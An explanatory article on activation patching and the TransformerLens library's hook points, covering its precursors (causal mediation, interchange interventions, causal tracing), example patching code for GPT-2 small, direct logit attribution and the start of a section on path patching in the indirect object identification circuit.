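# TransformerLens hook points and the rise of activation patching in interpretability research

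## What activation patching measures and where it came from

TransformerLens is an open-source Python library that lets researchers read or overwrite the intermediate values a language model computes. It was first released in 2022 as EasyTransformer. Activation patching is an experiment that requires this access. The researcher runs a model on two slightly different prompts, copies one intermediate value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Both the library and the experiment belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines as reverse engineering a neural network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

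Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, already called patching a standard technique for finding which components of a model matter for a given behaviour. TransformerLens was only about a year old at the time, but the main versions of the experiment predate it, having appeared between 2020 and early 2022. The library may have changed how many people ran the experiment and what they ran it on.

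### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text and scores every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). For example, the natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019.

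The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers in a small model. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a residual stream: a running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, then

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

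where $a$ is what the attention part of the layer adds and $m$ is what the MLP part adds. The final vector is therefore a plain sum of the original token vector and everything that the layers have written. This matters a good deal for patching, because a researcher can take one term out of the sum, put another in its place, and let the rest of the model run on.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer consists of parallel units called attention heads, and GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, or 144 in all. At every position, a head computes three short vectors from the stream, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head then adds up the value vectors according to those weights and writes the result into the stream at the query's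 position. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, and values determine what information the head moves. For example, if a head's query at the final "to" matches its key at "Mary", the head can bring information about Mary to the position where the model predicts the next word. In such models, no position receives information from a later one. Researchers write heads as layer.head and count from zero, so 9.9 is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

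A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies the result by a second matrix and adds the output to the residual stream.

After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream at the last position into one score per token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one:

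$$LD = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John}) = \ln \frac{P(\text{Mary})}{P(\text{John})}$$

Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 generated sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The right name outscored the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49%, since much of the remainder went to words that are neither name. That probably explains why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses IOI as a test task for the same model, reports an accuracy of roughly 80%, since a prompt can fail there when a third word ranks first. The logit difference ignores third words, so it is a poor measure of how well GPT-2 completes sentences, but it suits patching studies of IOI, which examine how the model chooses between two names.

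### Three runs and a ratio

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt, here the sentence about Mary and John, produces the behaviour under study. The corrupted prompt is an altered version with a different right answer. For IOI, a simple way to make one is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" and changes the right answer to "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

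Zhang and Nanda set out the procedure as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the researcher feeds in the clean prompt and saves the activations (the intermediate values) of the components of interest.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt and records the output.
3. In the patched run, the researcher feeds in the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation, say the output of head 9.9, with the value saved from the clean run. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered stream.

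The question is how far the third run has moved from the corrupted answer back towards the clean one. With the logit difference always taken as Mary minus John, the normalised effect is

$$\text{effect} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean one. In a made-up example, the clean run gives 3.5 and the corrupted run gives −3.5, because "John" now has the higher logit by the same margin. If the patched run gives 0, the effect is (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5, so the patch has closed half the gap. The model gives the two names equal logits in the patched run, which does not mean it answers correctly half the time.

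Researchers usually repeat the third run for every component of a given type, such as all 144 heads, average over many prompt pairs, and plot the results as a grid in which a few cells stand out. These grids are easy to overinterpret. The effects of different components need not add up to 1. A late component's effect also includes contributions from earlier layers, because the copied activation already carries what those layers added in the clean run. Patching the whole residual stream at the last token, just before the conversion to logits, therefore always gives an effect of exactly 1 and is uninformative. Effects can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If a patch had moved the invented logit difference from −3.5 to −4.2, the effect would be −0.1, meaning that the patched component lowered the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. When the clean and corrupted runs give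 nearly the same logit difference, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is useless.

Patching can only detect components whose activations differ between the two runs, so the choice of prompts determines which components an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark. Using an Italian version of the original sentence instead keeps the landmark and the fact about it the same, and locates the components that process the language.

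### How ablation differs

Ablation is an older and blunter way to test whether a component matters. It removes the component's contribution to see how the model's behavior changes. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They suspected that this was because zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, which zero ablation also removes.

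They therefore used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Their reference set kept the grammar of the IOI sentences but put three unrelated names in the three name slots, so that no name appeared twice and none stood out as the answer. The average preserves what these sentences have in common, such as the fact that a head is writing some name, but loses which name. They averaged within each sentence template separately because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

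Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with its value on another prompt, which makes it almost the same as patching. Heimersheim and Nanda treat it as patching corrupted activations into a clean run, which they call noising. The procedure described above does the reverse, patching clean activations into a corrupted run, and they call it denoising.

The remaining difference is that ablation removes everything a component contributes, while patching changes one chosen part of it. The two IOI prompts first differ at the third name, and information flows only forwards, so every activation before that name is the same in both runs, and patching any of them has exactly zero effect. Zeroing the residual stream at the first "Mary", however, would very likely ruin the answer, since the model could no longer retrieve the name from there. The ablation would show that the model depends on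 something at that position. This patching experiment can't show this, because it tests only what changes when John is no longer the giver.

Ablation has trouble distinguishing components that matter for a particular task from those that matter for every task. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers one at a time, performance on IOI stayed good except when they removed the first. But Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly influences the output whatever the task, so the result doesn't show that the layer has a role specific to IOI. Patching can have this problem too, since the same layer produced large effects in Zhang and Nanda's patching experiments on factual recall. A well-chosen pair of prompts reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

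### Mediation, interchange and tracing, 2020 to 2022

Before 2020, researchers commonly studied activations with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property, such as a word's grammatical number, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. Some researchers had already intervened on activations directly. In 2018, for example, Giulianelli and colleagues used gradients from a probe to adjust the hidden states of a recurrent language model. Their method produced a new, artificial activation, whereas patching copies in a real one from another run.

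Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took their version of activation patching from causal inference, particularly Judea Pearl's work. In Pearl's example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator, and the analyst wants to know how much of the drug's total effect runs through it. Vig and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin.

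They studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2 at several sizes. Given "The nurse said that", their example model assigned "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure how much of this change passes through one neuron, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set that neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and computed the ratio again. They called the resulting change the indirect effect. This procedure is activation patching, though they didn't use that name. They also did the reverse, changing the prompt while holding the neuron at its old value, to measure the direct effect. For attention heads, they patched the attention weights, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people.

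They wanted to know whether the bias is spread through the network or sits in a few places. In GPT-2 small it was concentrated, since patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them. They also pointed out that a researcher can run the same model on the same sentence under any intervention, an advantage over medicine, where a doctor can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

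In the same year, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, arrived at nearly the same operation from a different question, whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They fine-tuned BERT, a transformer from Google, to judge whether one sentence entails another. "Dance" entails "move", but "not move" entails "not dance", so a simple algorithm can solve the task by working out the relation between the two words, storing it, and reversing it if the sentence contains "not".

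If BERT does this, some internal vector should store the word relation. Replacing that vector with the one from another sentence pair should flip the answer when the word relation differs between the two examples, and leave it unchanged when the relation is the same. They called this replacement an interchange intervention. They picked the most promising of 36 candidate locations and ran about 7 million interchanges there, one for each pair of examples in their dataset. BERT matched the algorithm's predictions throughout several subsets of the data, the largest with 98 of the 2,678 examples. Chance alone would almost never have produced a subset above 20, but the match covered only a small part of the data, which is consistent with the "partially" in the title. Probes had found the word relation at nearly all 36 locations.

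Geiger, Lu and colleagues formalized the procedure in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). Their toy example is a network that adds three numbers, with the hypothesis that a certain location L holds the sum of the first two. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the vector at L with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The hypothesized algorithm counts as a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way for every pair of inputs, and likewise for the algorithm's other variables. This standard is much stricter than requiring a large effect, because it specifies in advance what each patch should do. On a harder entailment dataset, they found sizeable subsets on which BERT, with about 88% accuracy, met the standard. The subsets were much smaller for an older recurrent architecture that scored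 46%.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (February 2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues investigated where a language model recalls facts. GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In a method called causal tracing, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, without using a second sentence, and then restored a single internal state to its clean value. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one state at the subject's last token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The normalised effect, calculated with probability instead of logit difference, is about 0.47.

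MLP outputs at that token had much larger effects than attention outputs, with peaks of 6.6 and 1.6 points respectively. When Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values and repeated the trace, the states in the lowest layers lost their effect. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts as the model processes the subject. However, Zhang and Nanda later found a much weaker peak when they swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise.

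### Why one experiment has several names

All three lines of work overwrite an activation with its value from another run. They differ in which run the activation is copied from and in what the researchers counted as the result.

| Name | Activation comes from | Activation goes into | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues) | The edited prompt ("man") | The original prompt ("nurse") | Relative change in the ratio of "he" to "she" |
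| Interchange intervention (Geiger and colleagues) | Any other example | The example under test | Whether the answer matches the algorithm's |
| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | The clean prompt | The same prompt with noise on the subject | Change in the probability of the right answer |

Each of the older names comes from the question behind the experiment. Mediation is a term for dividing an effect among the routes it takes, an interchange tests a claim about what a vector stands for, and tracing suggests a search for a location. "Activation patching" describes the operation rather than a purpose, which may be part of why it works as a general label. The older names are still in use, but their meanings can vary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some authors use it for the version with random noise and others for any patching from a clean run into a corrupted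 one.

Geiger and his co-authors cited the mediation study in 2020, and Meng and colleagues credited both it and Pearl for their definitions. Wang and colleagues presented path patching, a variant that follows an effect along chosen connections only, as a generalisation of that study's method. The early experiments did not need a dedicated library. Vig and colleagues loaded their models through Transformers, Hugging Face's general-purpose package, and wrote their own code for the interventions. Both they and Meng and colleagues published their code. In the restoration step, Meng and colleagues wrote that they "hook" the model so that it has to output the clean state at one token and one layer. TransformerLens later built its interface around hooks.

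## How TransformerLens exposes a model's activations, 2021 to 2022

TransformerLens took its main idea from a tool that people outside Anthropic, an AI company, could not use. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the tool in December 2021. The researchers published this description with their paper on the residual stream, as background on how they ran their experiments.

### Garcon and its probe points

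Researchers usually study a small model in a notebook, an interactive document that mixes code and plots. They attach functions to the model with hooks, a feature of the Python library PyTorch, which many of them use to write neural networks. This approach doesn't suit a model spread over several machines, because no single program holds all of its activations. Garcon keeps such a model running on a server, and the researcher connects to it from the notebook.

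Anthropic's researchers used the term "probe points" for named places inside the model, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`. The researcher attaches a function to a probe point and runs the model. The function receives the tensor (the array of numbers) at that place. If it returns a new tensor, the model uses that one from there on, and if it returns nothing, the model keeps the original. Researchers can therefore read, ablate or patch an activation in the same way, changing only the code inside the function.

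Elhage and colleagues decided against saving every activation for researchers to look through afterwards, because large models produce too much data. A function that runs on the server can shrink the data before sending it, for example by keeping only one token position. To find the texts that activate each MLP neuron most strongly, they ran up to millions of examples through a model while a function at each layer kept a running list of the top ten. They judged that sending back the full activations would have been orders of magnitude slower.

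The team came to use Garcon for nearly all its interpretability work, even on models small enough for a notebook, partly because a server that stays on already has the model loaded. This shortens the "time to first plot", a measure they borrowed from users of the Julia programming language. The developers were judging their own tool and gave no measurements, but quick exploration was already an explicit goal before TransformerLens existed.

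### From EasyTransformer to TransformerLens

Neel Nanda, the second author of the Garcon description, left Anthropic in 2022, probably in the spring. In *Interlude*, he wrote that he left "a few months" before *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), which came out on 15 August. He began doing independent research and no longer had access to Garcon.

In his creator's note in the TransformerLens README, he said he wrote a replacement because he was frustrated that there was plenty of good open-source software for using or training models, but very little for examining how they work internally. He also wanted people to be able to enter the field without a job at a company that had its own infrastructure. He argued that many important problems needed only a small model and a notebook on Colab, Google's hosted service. He credited Garcon with inspiring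 the core features, and Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with showing him how good infrastructure could help exploratory work.

An early package page for TransformerLens also describes the design principle of keeping the gap between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result as small as possible. Nanda wanted research to "feel like play". The page is good evidence of what he intended, but not of whether the library changed what other people did. Unseal, another open-source Python package for mechanistic interpretability, also provides hooks for transformers.

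TransformerLens was originally called EasyTransformer. Its exact release date is unclear, but it was in public use by 1 November 2022, when Nanda posted *Real-Time Research Recording*, a video of himself using "a library I'm writing called EasyTransformer", with code for viewers to follow. Wang and colleagues had already built the code for their IOI study on it. *Results from the interpretability hackathon* shows that Nanda still used the old name in his introductory talk at the event, which ran from 11 to 13 November (Alignment Jam, 2022).

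The new name therefore came after mid-November 2022. The library's suggested citation dates "TransformerLens" to 2022, which suggests the renaming happened before the new year, but the date could also refer to the first release under the old name. The tutorial *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* and the version 1.0.0 page both introduce TransformerLens as "formerly known as EasyTransformer". Nanda made some incompatible changes after the renaming, so older research code may need the older version.

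### What a hook point does

PyTorch builds a model out of modules. A module is a piece of the network with its own parameters and a function, `forward`, that turns its input into its output. Modules can contain other modules. For example, a transformer contains layers, and each layer contains an attention module and an MLP module. Researchers can register a function called a forward hook on any module. After the module computes its output, PyTorch passes that output to the hook, which can replace it.

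These hooks only work on modules, and many interesting values are not the output of any module. For example, an attention module may compute its queries, keys and attention weights inside a single `forward` function. A hook on that module can access its input and output, but not these intermediate values.

Nanda's solution was to pass each such value through a module that does nothing. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* defines a `HookPoint` as an identity module, meaning that its output equals its input. In simplified form, the attention code contains these two lines:

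```python
self.hook_q = HookPoint()                   # when building the model
q = self.hook_q(x @ self.W_Q + self.b_Q)    # on every run
```

The second line computes the queries and passes them through the hook point. If no hook is attached, the hook point returns them unchanged. But because the queries are now a module's output, an ordinary PyTorch hook can read or replace them. The hook point is named for its place in the model, such as `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` for the queries of layer 5.

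A hook function takes two arguments, the activation and the hook point itself. As in Garcon, it returns either a replacement of the same shape or nothing. A function can also change an activation by accident, because any edit it makes directly to the tensor it receives takes effect even if it returns nothing. Backward hooks work the same way on gradients, and researchers later used these gradients to estimate many patching results at once.

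Most users never attach hooks by hand, because two methods do it for them. The first, `run_with_cache`, runs the model with a storing function at every hook point. It returns the logits and a cache, a dictionary that maps each hook point's name to its activation. Elhage and colleagues rejected this option for large models, but it is practical here because the models are small. For a 15-token prompt, the default cache for GPT-2 small holds about 2.7 million numbers, or 11 megabytes at four bytes each. The cache grows quickly with prompt length because the attention weights include an entry for every pair of positions. At GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens, it takes about 1.9 gigabytes for one prompt. A `names_filter` argument restricts the cache to chosen activations.

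The second method, `run_with_hooks`, takes a list of pairs, each with a name and a function. It attaches the functions, runs the model once and removes them. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses it to set the value vectors of head 0.8 to zero on a 33-token text. The model's average loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the probability it assigns to the actual next token falls by a factor of about 4.3.

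The clean-up matters because a hook left attached alters every later run without warning. In early versions, an error during a run could leave hooks attached. Version 1.1.0 fixed this, according to the release notes reproduced in Safety's *Transformer-lens*, a page in the software security company's package database.

Hook functions can also compute a result and store only that, as in Garcon. Nanda's demo searches for induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by attending to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence. He runs the model on ten sequences of 50 random tokens, each repeated once. In the second half, an induction head should attend to the token 49 positions back. His hook averages that attention for each head, so the search stores 144 scores instead of 14.4 million attention weights. Head 5.5 has a very high score.

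### The names and what they hold

GPT-2 small has 17 named activations in each layer and four outside the layers, for a total of 208 by default. The table lists the main ones for a layer, omitting the layer prefix (such as `blocks.5.`) and the first dimension of each shape, which is the number of prompts.

| Name | What it holds | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | The residual stream as it enters the layer | position × 768 |
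| `attn.hook_q`, `attn.hook_k`, `attn.hook_v` | Each head's queries, keys and values | position × 12 × 64 |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | The query-key scores before the softmax | 12 × position × position |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | The attention weights after the softmax | 12 × position × position |
| `attn.hook_z` | Each head's weighted sum of values, before the output matrix | position × 12 × 64 |
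| `hook_attn_out` | What all the layer's heads together add to the stream | position × 768 |
| `hook_resid_mid` | The stream between the attention and MLP parts | position × 768 |
| `mlp.hook_pre`, `mlp.hook_post` | The MLP's neurons before and after the nonlinear function | position × 3,072 |
| `hook_mlp_out` | What the MLP adds to the stream | position × 768 |
| `hook_resid_post` | The stream as it leaves the layer | position × 768 |

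The names closely follow the residual stream equation. `hook_attn_out` and `hook_mlp_out` are the two added terms, $a$ and $m$, and `hook_resid_post` is the resulting sum. The choice of hook point also determines what an experiment tests. Patching `hook_pattern` changes a head's attention weights but not its values, and patching `hook_v` does the reverse. Patching `hook_z` changes the head's whole contribution, whether the difference came from the weights or the values.

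### A patching sweep and its cost

The code below patches each head of GPT-2 small in turn, using the IOI pair with Mary and John. It leaves out the imports.

```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
clean = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = clean.replace("John gave", "Mary gave")
mary, john = [model.to_single_token(n) for n in (" Mary", " John")]
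diff = lambda out: (out[0, -1, mary] - out[0, -1, john]).item()

out, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
high, low = diff(out), diff(model(corrupted))
effect = torch.zeros(12, 12)
for layer in range(12):
    for head in range(12):
        def patch(z, hook):
            z[:, :, head] = cache[hook.name][:, :, head]
            return z
        place = f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z"
        out = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(place, patch)])
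        effect[layer, head] = (diff(out) - low) / (high - low)
```

The first five lines load the model and define the prompts and the logit difference. The sweep takes about a dozen lines and contains the three runs Zhang and Nanda describe. The clean run fills the cache, the corrupted run gives the baseline, and the patched run happens inside the loop. The last line computes the normalised effect, and one more line would plot the 12 × 12 grid.

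This sweep needs 144 patched passes, one per head, plus the two ordinary runs. Patching the residual stream at each layer and position takes similar compute. The library adds a beginning-of-text marker to the 14-token prompt, so there are 15 positions and 12 × 15 = 180 passes. The two prompts match at the first ten positions, so 120 of these passes are wasted and only the last five columns of the grid carry information.

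Patching smaller components takes many more passes. Patching every head separately at every position takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 passes, and patching each MLP neuron takes 12 × 3,072 = 36,864. If one pass took a twentieth of a second, patching each of the 144 heads at all positions together would take about seven seconds, while patching each neuron would take about half an hour. With a seven-second wait, a researcher can change a prompt and see the new results almost at once, which probably made whole heads an attractive unit of study.

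The main TransformerLens demo patches the residual stream on a similar pair of IOI prompts. The important information stays at the repeated name through the early layers, and then heads in layers 7 and 8 move it to the last token. Version 1.1.0 added ready-made functions for such patching sweeps, with a demonstration, so users no longer had to write the loop themselves.

### The same patch without the library

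Hugging Face's Transformers package, which Vig and colleagues used, also runs on PyTorch, so a researcher can patch its version of GPT-2 with ordinary hooks. Suppose the aim is to patch the value vectors of head 9.9. Hugging Face's code computes queries, keys and values in one step, with a module named `c_attn` that outputs 2,304 numbers per token. The queries fill the first 768, the keys the next 768 and the values the rest. Each head has 64 numbers in each block, so the values of the tenth head start at 1,536 + 9 × 64 = 2,112:

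```python
def patch(module, inputs, output):
    output = output.clone()
    output[:, :, 2112:2176] = saved[:, :, 2112:2176]
    return output

handle = hf_model.transformer.h[9].attn.c_attn.register_forward_hook(patch)
logits = hf_model(tokens).logits
handle.remove()
```

This is only slightly longer than the TransformerLens version, but it is easier to get wrong. A researcher who wrote `1344:1408` would patch the head's keys instead of its values, and the code would still run without an error and produce a believable number. TransformerLens stores queries, keys and values separately and gives heads their own dimension, so the head's values are in `blocks.9.attn.hook_v` at head index 9.

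Other values take more work. No module in Hugging Face's GPT-2 outputs the residual stream between the attention and MLP parts. A hook can change the stream at the input to the MLP's normalisation step, but this alters only the MLP's input, because the model also carries the unchanged stream past the MLP to the next layer. Patching `hook_resid_mid` in TransformerLens alters both the MLP's input and the stream carried past it. Attention weights are computed inside the attention module's own code, so replacing them means finding a submodule they pass through or rewriting that code.

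A script for one model may also fail on the next, because Hugging Face's models differ in their module names and weight layouts. Nanda instead wrote one transformer implementation, `HookedTransformer`, and loaded the weights of different models into it. By the time of the current demo, it supported more than 40 models. He reruns the search for induction heads on DistilGPT-2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, by changing only the model name. On the 1.0.0 package page, Nanda admits that code covering so many slightly different models is hard to read. Someone also has to adapt each new architecture to `HookedTransformer`, and that burden later led the maintainers to TransformerBridge, which wraps Hugging Face's own models.

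TransformerLens mainly saved labour and removed some opportunities for silent mistakes. It didn't make a new kind of experiment possible, since Meng and colleagues had already used their own code to patch activations in a model ten times larger than GPT-2 small.

### Direct logit attribution

Patching needs a new pass for every component. A second technique, direct logit attribution, gives each component a score from a single run. It relies on the fact that the final residual stream is a sum. At the last token,

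$$h = \sum_c c$$

where the terms $c$ are the token and position vectors, the outputs of the 144 heads, the outputs of the 12 MLP layers and some constant biases. If the model simply multiplied $h$ by its final matrix, splitting up the logit difference would be trivial. Let $u_{\text{Mary}}$ and $u_{\text{John}}$ be the matrix columns for the two names, and let $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. Then

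$$LD = h \cdot d = \sum_c c \cdot d$$

and each term's dot product with $d$ is its direct contribution.

GPT-2 has one more step, however. It applies layer normalisation (LayerNorm) every time a layer reads from the stream, and once more before the final matrix. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned scale $\gamma$, and adds a learned bias $\beta$:

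$$\text{LN}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar{h}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear, so they apply to each term of the sum separately. The division is the exception, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector. Direct logit attribution deals with this by taking the $\sigma$ from the actual run and treating it as a constant, which gives

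$$LD = \sum_c \frac{d \cdot \left(\gamma \odot (c - \bar{c})\right)}{\sigma} + d \cdot \beta$$

In TransformerLens, `decompose_resid` splits the residual stream into terms, and `apply_ln_to_stack` applies the recorded LayerNorm scale to them. The terms' contributions add up exactly to the model's logit difference.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has a stream of width 4, with $d = (2, 1, -1, 0)$, every $\gamma$ equal to 1, and $\beta$ equal to 0. All the vectors below already have a mean of zero.

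| Term | Vector | Dot product with $d$ | Contribution, with $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (1, 0, 0, −1) | 2 | 1.0 |
| Head | (1, 1, −2, 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| MLP | (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sum | (2, 2, −2, −2) | 8 | 4.0 |

The head accounts for 2.5 of the total logit difference of 4, but removing it lowers the difference by only about 1.55, even if the MLP's output stays the same. Without the head, the stream is (1, 1, 0, −2), its standard deviation drops to about 1.22, and the logit difference is 3 / 1.22, or about 2.45. The score correctly divides up the logit difference in one run, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a different run.

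A larger limitation of direct logit attribution is that it can miss components that affect the answer only through later components. For example, if an early head only influences where a later head attends, its output may have a dot product with $d$ near zero. The head would then score near zero, even though patching it could change the answer completely. Patching finds such heads as well as the components that write the answer directly.

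### Why the library changes the weights

By default, `HookedTransformer` rewrites a model's weights while loading them, so as to make this kind of calculation simpler. The first change, folding, removes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from LayerNorm. A weight matrix $W$ with bias $b$ always follows them, and

$$W(\gamma \odot x + \beta) + b = (W \, \text{diag}(\gamma))\, x + (W\beta + b)$$

The library can therefore store the two bracketed expressions on the right as the new matrix and bias, and LayerNorm only has to centre and divide.

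The second change is centring. Every component that reads the stream first subtracts the mean, so the mean has no effect. The library therefore adjusts every matrix that writes to the stream so that its output has a mean of zero. With both changes, a term's contribution is $c \cdot d / \sigma$, where $d$ now comes from the folded matrix.

These two changes alter the model's intermediate values but not its predictions. A residual stream vector from `HookedTransformer` will therefore generally differ from the one Hugging Face's GPT-2 computes on the same text. Anyone comparing activations across the two packages has to turn the changes off or account for them.

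GPT-2's final matrix has no bias, but folding turns the last LayerNorm's $\beta$ into one, which adds a fixed number to each token's logit. Nanda found that this number mostly follows how common the token is. It is 7.03 for the comma and 6.98 for " the", but about −3.8 for unusual tokens such as " RandomRedditor". It is 2.90 for " John" and 1.60 for " Mary", so the bias favours " John" by 1.30 before the attention heads contribute anything. That is more than a third of the average logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for IOI.

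The preference is visible in the demo's patching example. The logit of John minus that of Mary is 4.276 when John is the right answer and −2.738 when Mary is. Without a preference, the two values would be equal in size. They average 0.77 in John's favour, which is less than the fixed bias, so the rest of the model must favour Mary by about half a point on these prompts. The fixed bias doesn't affect the normalised patching effect, because it cancels in each subtraction. In direct logit attribution, it remains as a constant that doesn't come from any head or MLP, and researchers can cancel it by averaging over prompts with the two names swapped.

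### Single connections between components

Hook points make it easy to change a component's output for every later component at once, but testing a single connection between two components is more awkward. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether head 8.6 affects head 9.9's attention pattern through its query. Patching the output of 8.6 doesn't isolate that connection, because it changes the stream for every later component, including the MLP in layer 8 and all the other heads in layer 9. Patching the query of 9.9 has a different problem, since it brings in the clean contributions of every earlier component, not just 8.6.

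The researcher has to change head 8.6's contribution only in the version of the residual stream that head 9.9's query reads. To do this, they work out what 8.6 wrote in both runs, subtract the corrupted contribution from the input to layer 9 and add the clean one. They then normalise the result, multiply it by 9.9's query matrix and place the new query at `hook_q`. The default hooks provide all the values needed, but the calculation is fiddly, and it is easy to normalise with the wrong scale.

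With the optional setting `use_attn_result`, TransformerLens computes each head's contribution to the residual stream separately and exposes it at `hook_result`. The default `hook_attn_out` gives only the sum over heads. With `use_split_qkv_input`, each head receives separate copies of the stream for its query, key and value, at `hook_q_input`, `hook_k_input` and `hook_v_input`. A hook can then add the change in head 8.6's output to the query input of head 9.9 without changing the other copies. Similarly, `use_hook_mlp_in` gives the MLP its own copy of the stream.

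These settings are off by default and use a lot of memory. In GPT-2 small, each of the four per-head activations has 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers per token, so together they add 36,864 numbers per token in each layer. The default activations, excluding the attention scores and weights, total about 14,600.

GPT-2 small also has far more connections than components. It has 144 attention heads but 9,504 connections counting only pairs of heads in different layers, or 28,512 if queries, keys and values count separately. Wang and colleagues tested selected connections with path patching, using code they built on EasyTransformer.

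## The indirect object identification circuit and path patching, 2022

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their IOI study in November 2022. They introduced path patching in the study and used it to trace how GPT-2 small comes to prefer "Mary" to "John". They found a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. It had 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, though they give the number as 28 in the abstract of the 2023 conference version. To their knowledge, the study was the largest end-to-end attempt at reverse engineering a natural behaviour in a language model.

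### The sentences and the reference prompts

"Interpretability in the Wild" studies IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The paper uses sentences generated from 15 templates, such as "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to [A]". The names came from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects from a short hand-made list. Every inserted word was a single token, which kept the positions aligned between sentences. Each template was also used with the first two names swapped, so a model can't solve the task by always choosing the name in a particular position. The full model's mean logit difference on these sentences is 3.56, which is the baseline for the results that follow.

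No name repeats in the reference prompts (as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to"). The team replaced each ablated head's output with its average over these prompts, and took the activations for path patching from individual reference prompts. Averages over IOI sentences would have worked poorly for ablation because every IOI sentence repeats a name, so the average would still carry the information that some name is repeated. The team used such averages in an earlier version of the work, and found that ablating the heads that detect the repeated name had little effect.

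### Path patching, pass by pass

Suppose the question is whether head 7.9 affects head 9.9 through its query. Ordinary patching can't isolate this connection, because the heads in layer 8 would react to the change as well. Path patching measures only the effect that doesn't run through other heads. It needs a sender (here 7.9), one or more receivers (here the query of 9.9) and two prompts, and it takes four forward passes:

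1. Run the model on the reference prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the IOI sentence and save all activations.
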